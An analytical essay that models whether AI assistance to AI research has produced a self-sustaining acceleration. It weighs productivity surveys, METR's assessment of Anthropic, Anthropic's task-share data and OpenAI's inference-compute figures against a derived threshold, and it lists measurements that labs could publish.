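Suppose a laboratory adopts an AI tool that doubles its research effort once and never improves. Let λ and β equal 1, and suppose A has been tripling every year, as has research effort through growth in staff and computing power. When the tool arrives, the growth rate of A doubles. The extra discoveries then make later ones harder to find, so growth falls to 1.2 times its old rate after one year and 1.06 times after two. In the long run, A is twice as high as it would have been without the tool but grows no faster.

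For the pace to stay doubled, AI has to keep adding to research effort as it improves. Let x be the strength of the loop, which is the product of the three factors in the earlier condition: the returns to research (r), the response of research effort to capability (h) and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency (m). If the other research inputs grow at a rate g_O and training compute at g_T, A eventually grows at

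g_A = r g_O + x (g_A + g_T)

Adding g_T to both sides and rearranging gives the growth of effective training compute, A × T:

g_A + g_T = (r g_O + g_T) / (1−x)

An x of 0.5 therefore doubles the growth of effective compute, and with it the number of points that models gain each year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The faster growth lasts only as long as companies keep adding staff and chips. With an x above 1, the acceleration would continue even if they stopped adding them.

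### Fifteen per cent per index point

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether the loop had reached that point by September 2026. They set the returns to research at 1 and the response of capability at 6.5. One more point on the index would then have to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

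No study measures this directly, so they used what Anthropic's engineers say about their own work. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, researchers had no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive at all. In the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain per point is

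ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9%. Multiplying by 6.5 gives an x of 0.56. To reach the threshold, research effort would have had to rise almost 12-fold over the 16 points, not fourfold. An x of 0.56 is still a strong loop. If it lasted, it would eventually make effective compute grow 2.3 times as fast as it would without feedback.

The 9% is probably too high for the period as a whole. Engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to a similar staff survey because its sample was small, its questions were coarse, and people find it hard to judge such effects accurately. METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling would reduce the gain per point to about 4%.

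Also, the fourfold figure describes only people's work, whereas the condition concerns all of research, including experiments. If labour has a weight of one-third, as its share of training costs suggests, quadrupling it raises research effort only 1.6-fold. The gain per point is then about 3%, and x is 0.19.

Controlled trials may understate how much AI helps. METR (2026) found that AI slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025, but newer data suggested that it had begun to speed them up. In a February update, METR called its measured effect a likely lower bound, because the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI were often missing from the trial.

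An average over 16 points may also understate what the latest models add. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The public figures are consistent with research effort rising only 1.5-fold over the first ten points and fourfold over all 16. In that case, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last six points would add about 16%, just above the threshold.

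The threshold also changes with r, the returns to research. The next table shows what the 9% would mean for different values of r, with the capability response held at 6.5.

| Returns to research, r | Gain needed per point | Total gain needed over 16 points | x if the gain is 9% | Eventual effect on the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% | 22-fold | 0.45 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 15% | 12-fold | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
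| 1.5 | 10% | 5-fold | 0.84 | 6.4 times |

At an r of about 1.8, a 9% gain would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Published estimates of r fall both above and below 1.8 and could be biased in either direction, so even if the engineers are right about their own productivity, the calibration doesn't establish whether the feedback is strong enough.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of progress inside an AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, starting in August. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

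METR estimates that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has doubled from its March 2024 to October 2025 baseline, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times is also plausible. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

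Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that Anthropic might tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that results from the public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in pace, but that results from the unreleased internal models rule this out.

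The index roughly follows the logarithm of effective compute, so METR measured how fast A × T was growing. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which leaves better algorithms, data and training methods as the remaining explanations. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

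A capability index can rise faster for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability began rising faster around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, before AI was doing much AI research. It warned that progress might not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

METR's estimate doesn't show whether x is above or below 1. In the formula for steady growth, a doubled pace corresponds to an x of 0.5, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to an x of 0.23 to 0.67. But the formula applies only when x is below 1, so it can't show that the loop is subcritical. It also requires a steady pace, which Anthropic is unlikely to have reached so soon.

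Suppose instead that the feedback began suddenly and the pace had doubled one year later. Suppose also that r is 1 and that, before the feedback began, A and the other research inputs were tripling each year while training compute grew 4.5-fold. If λ is 1, the doubling implies an x of about 0.64. If λ is 0.5, it implies an x of about 0.95, because research effort has to rise more to produce the same increase in discoveries. The doubling is therefore consistent with a loop far below the threshold or very close to it, depending on λ, which nobody has measured well for AI.

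### What the public could not see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. The progress estimates would help outsiders calculate r, and the bottleneck details might show whether h was likely to fall.

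METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

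An earlier disagreement shows how much private data can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2x and considered a true figure above 2x plausible, although it thought an overestimate more likely than an underestimate. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97x. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed low catastrophic risks but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

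### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of capability growth, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers the size of this productivity gain from METR's estimate. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Effective compute grows through both training compute and better algorithms. If algorithms previously supplied half of that growth and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the overall growth rate requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. If they supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI and uses a range of two to three times.

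Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI doesn't supply it. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers have to become 4 to 9 times as productive to make discoveries two to three times as fast. If experiments have a weight of two-thirds, the required gain is 8 to 27 times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the gain has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that researchers are now about ten times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

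The two numbers agree, but each is very uncertain. With equal weights, a tenfold gain in labour raises research effort only about 3.2-fold. That is an average of about 7% per point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, or less if Anthropic's internal models score higher than Opus 4.8. So researchers can speed up very substantially while the average gain per point stays well below the 15% threshold.

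The latest points could again be worth more than the average. If reported productivity rose from four to 12 times the level without AI, and labour had a weight of one-half, research effort rose 1.7-fold. Models would have had to gain fewer than four index points over that period to meet the threshold. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this, and the two reports may not be comparable. Cotra also warns that naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but that result requires the acceleration to compound.

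### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives a more direct account of who does the company's research. It covers the share of AI research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents, and how computing power is divided between uses. Only the first is relevant to how much machine labour goes into research.

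According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, meaning it did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

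The 26% is closest to f, the share of tasks that machines can do. It does not measure how much research effort rose, so it gives no value for h. If σ is 0.5, even unlimited machine labour on 26% of tasks would raise research labour only 1.8-fold, provided people moved to the other tasks. The tenfold gain that Cotra infers would require AI to also speed up much of the work that people still lead. The rapid change since February matters more for the feedback loop, because a rising f can strengthen feedback that bottlenecks would otherwise weaken.

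The ratings might also be wrong, since Claude judged its own role in the work. And a share of tasks does not show which tasks limit the pace of research. If the 74% of tasks that people lead includes the most important decisions about experiments, progress could depend mainly on those tasks.

Anthropic uses another measure for its own safety threshold. As Cotra describes it, the company's policy defines dramatic acceleration as observed or expected progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI rather than more computing power as the plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and in an amended securities filing on November 10 it said that it had. It based the decision on its overall pace and on the models it expected to build, not on what it had seen from its current ones.

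Cotra had already concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. But the threshold concerns the speed of progress, and an x of 0.5 could eventually be enough to meet it, so meeting it is not evidence that the loop can sustain itself.

### What OpenAI's inference figures measure

When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had risen 100-fold. This suggests that its researchers found AI agents worth much more computing power than before, but it doesn't show how much research they got in return.

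The announcement gave the growth of the share but not its size. A share that rises 100-fold must have started at 1% or less, but it could have ended almost anywhere. Under the budget rule from an earlier section, h equals γ times inference's share of all research spending. The table assumes that computing takes two-thirds of research spending, that γ is 0.3 and that r is 1.

| Coding inference before | Coding inference after | Share of all research spending | x |
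|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% of research compute | 1% | 0.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 6.7% | 0.13 |
| 0.5% | 50% | 33% | 0.65 |

The same 100-fold rise is therefore consistent with either a negligible feedback loop or one that more than doubles the pace of progress. The calculation also assumes that the company had fully adjusted its budget to the new agents. The shares understate h if spending had not yet risen to match the agents' usefulness, and overstate it if staff used agents freely because managers encouraged them to.

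OpenAI's count of agent-workdays and counts of code have a similar limitation. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to Anthropic's October securities filing, daily code contributions per engineer in the third quarter were more than 45 times the 2024 level.

A discussion of the eightfold figure, which followed an analysis by Kwa, gives a simple example of how code output can grow faster than research. Suppose programming used to take half of an engineer's time, and every piece of code required a fixed amount of other work. If programming then took no time at all, the engineer's output could at most double, including the output of code. An eightfold rise in code would mean that engineers had changed how they work, for instance by testing many more ideas of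 roughly the same quality. Those extra tests may have some value, but they would increase research output by far less than eightfold.

### Work that models still do badly

*Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), which Cunningham and colleagues cite, describes four attempts to have AI systems do research on their own. Trehan and Chopra found that the systems had weaknesses both in judgement and in carrying out the work. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 failed some of the debugging tasks that OpenAI drew from its own research. Experienced researchers can complete these tasks in hours or days.

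Weak judgement matters because, in the AI Futures Project's model, judgement is the main driver of progress after coding. These failures suggest that a laboratory could not yet hand over whole research projects to AI, but they do not show how much faster a researcher works with it. A flawed draft may save most of the time a project would have taken, or it may take nearly as long to correct.

Another problem is that the calibration measures capability with benchmarks. Chan and colleagues point out that better benchmark results do not always make people more productive. The gain in research per index point may therefore differ between companies and between models. A laboratory could also make its models more useful for research without raising their index scores, and the calibration would then underestimate the strength of the loop.

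Despite these weaknesses, Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold for an explosion, although productivity gains have not yet reached it.

Models have improved quickly on more tightly defined questions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 and almost all of them 15 months later. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers in 64% of AI research decisions in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. These results make a rising h plausible, but converting them into a gain in research effort requires knowing how much such decisions matter.

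### Figures that would locate the loop

Cunningham and colleagues say that measuring the strength of the loop over time is arguably the most important empirical task in judging whether a self-sustaining acceleration will occur. Laboratories could supply most of the missing data with a few figures.

| Figure | What it would help measure | Public evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research progress gained from a better model, with staff and computing power fixed | h | Surveys and programming trials |
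| Inference, experiments and staff as shares of research spending, over time | h and growth of research effort | A 100-fold rise in a share of unknown size |
| Total research spending and the prices of its inputs | Growth of research effort, and so r | Headcounts and estimates of chip stocks |
| Algorithmic efficiency at several scales, and training compute since 2024 | r and m | Estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year |
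| Share of technical advances that AI makes alone, and their cost | How far agents can replace people | Isolated examples |

Anthropic showed METR at least some of this information, so part of the obstacle is secrecy rather than measurement. A company might be willing to publish x without the figures behind it, since that would reveal less to competitors. But outsiders could not check the result unless an independent evaluator had access to the calculation.

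Measuring h, the response of research effort to capability, would still require an experiment. A laboratory could randomly assign its teams an older or a newer model, give them equal computing power and compare how much they improve a system's training efficiency. If the models were one index point apart, the laboratory would have to distinguish a gain of 15% from one of 9%, which is hard with few teams and unpredictable research. The difference would be easier to detect with models five points apart, because research effort would rise about 2.2-fold at the threshold but only 1.5-fold if each point added 9%. The laboratory would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models, because the gain per point appears to be changing.
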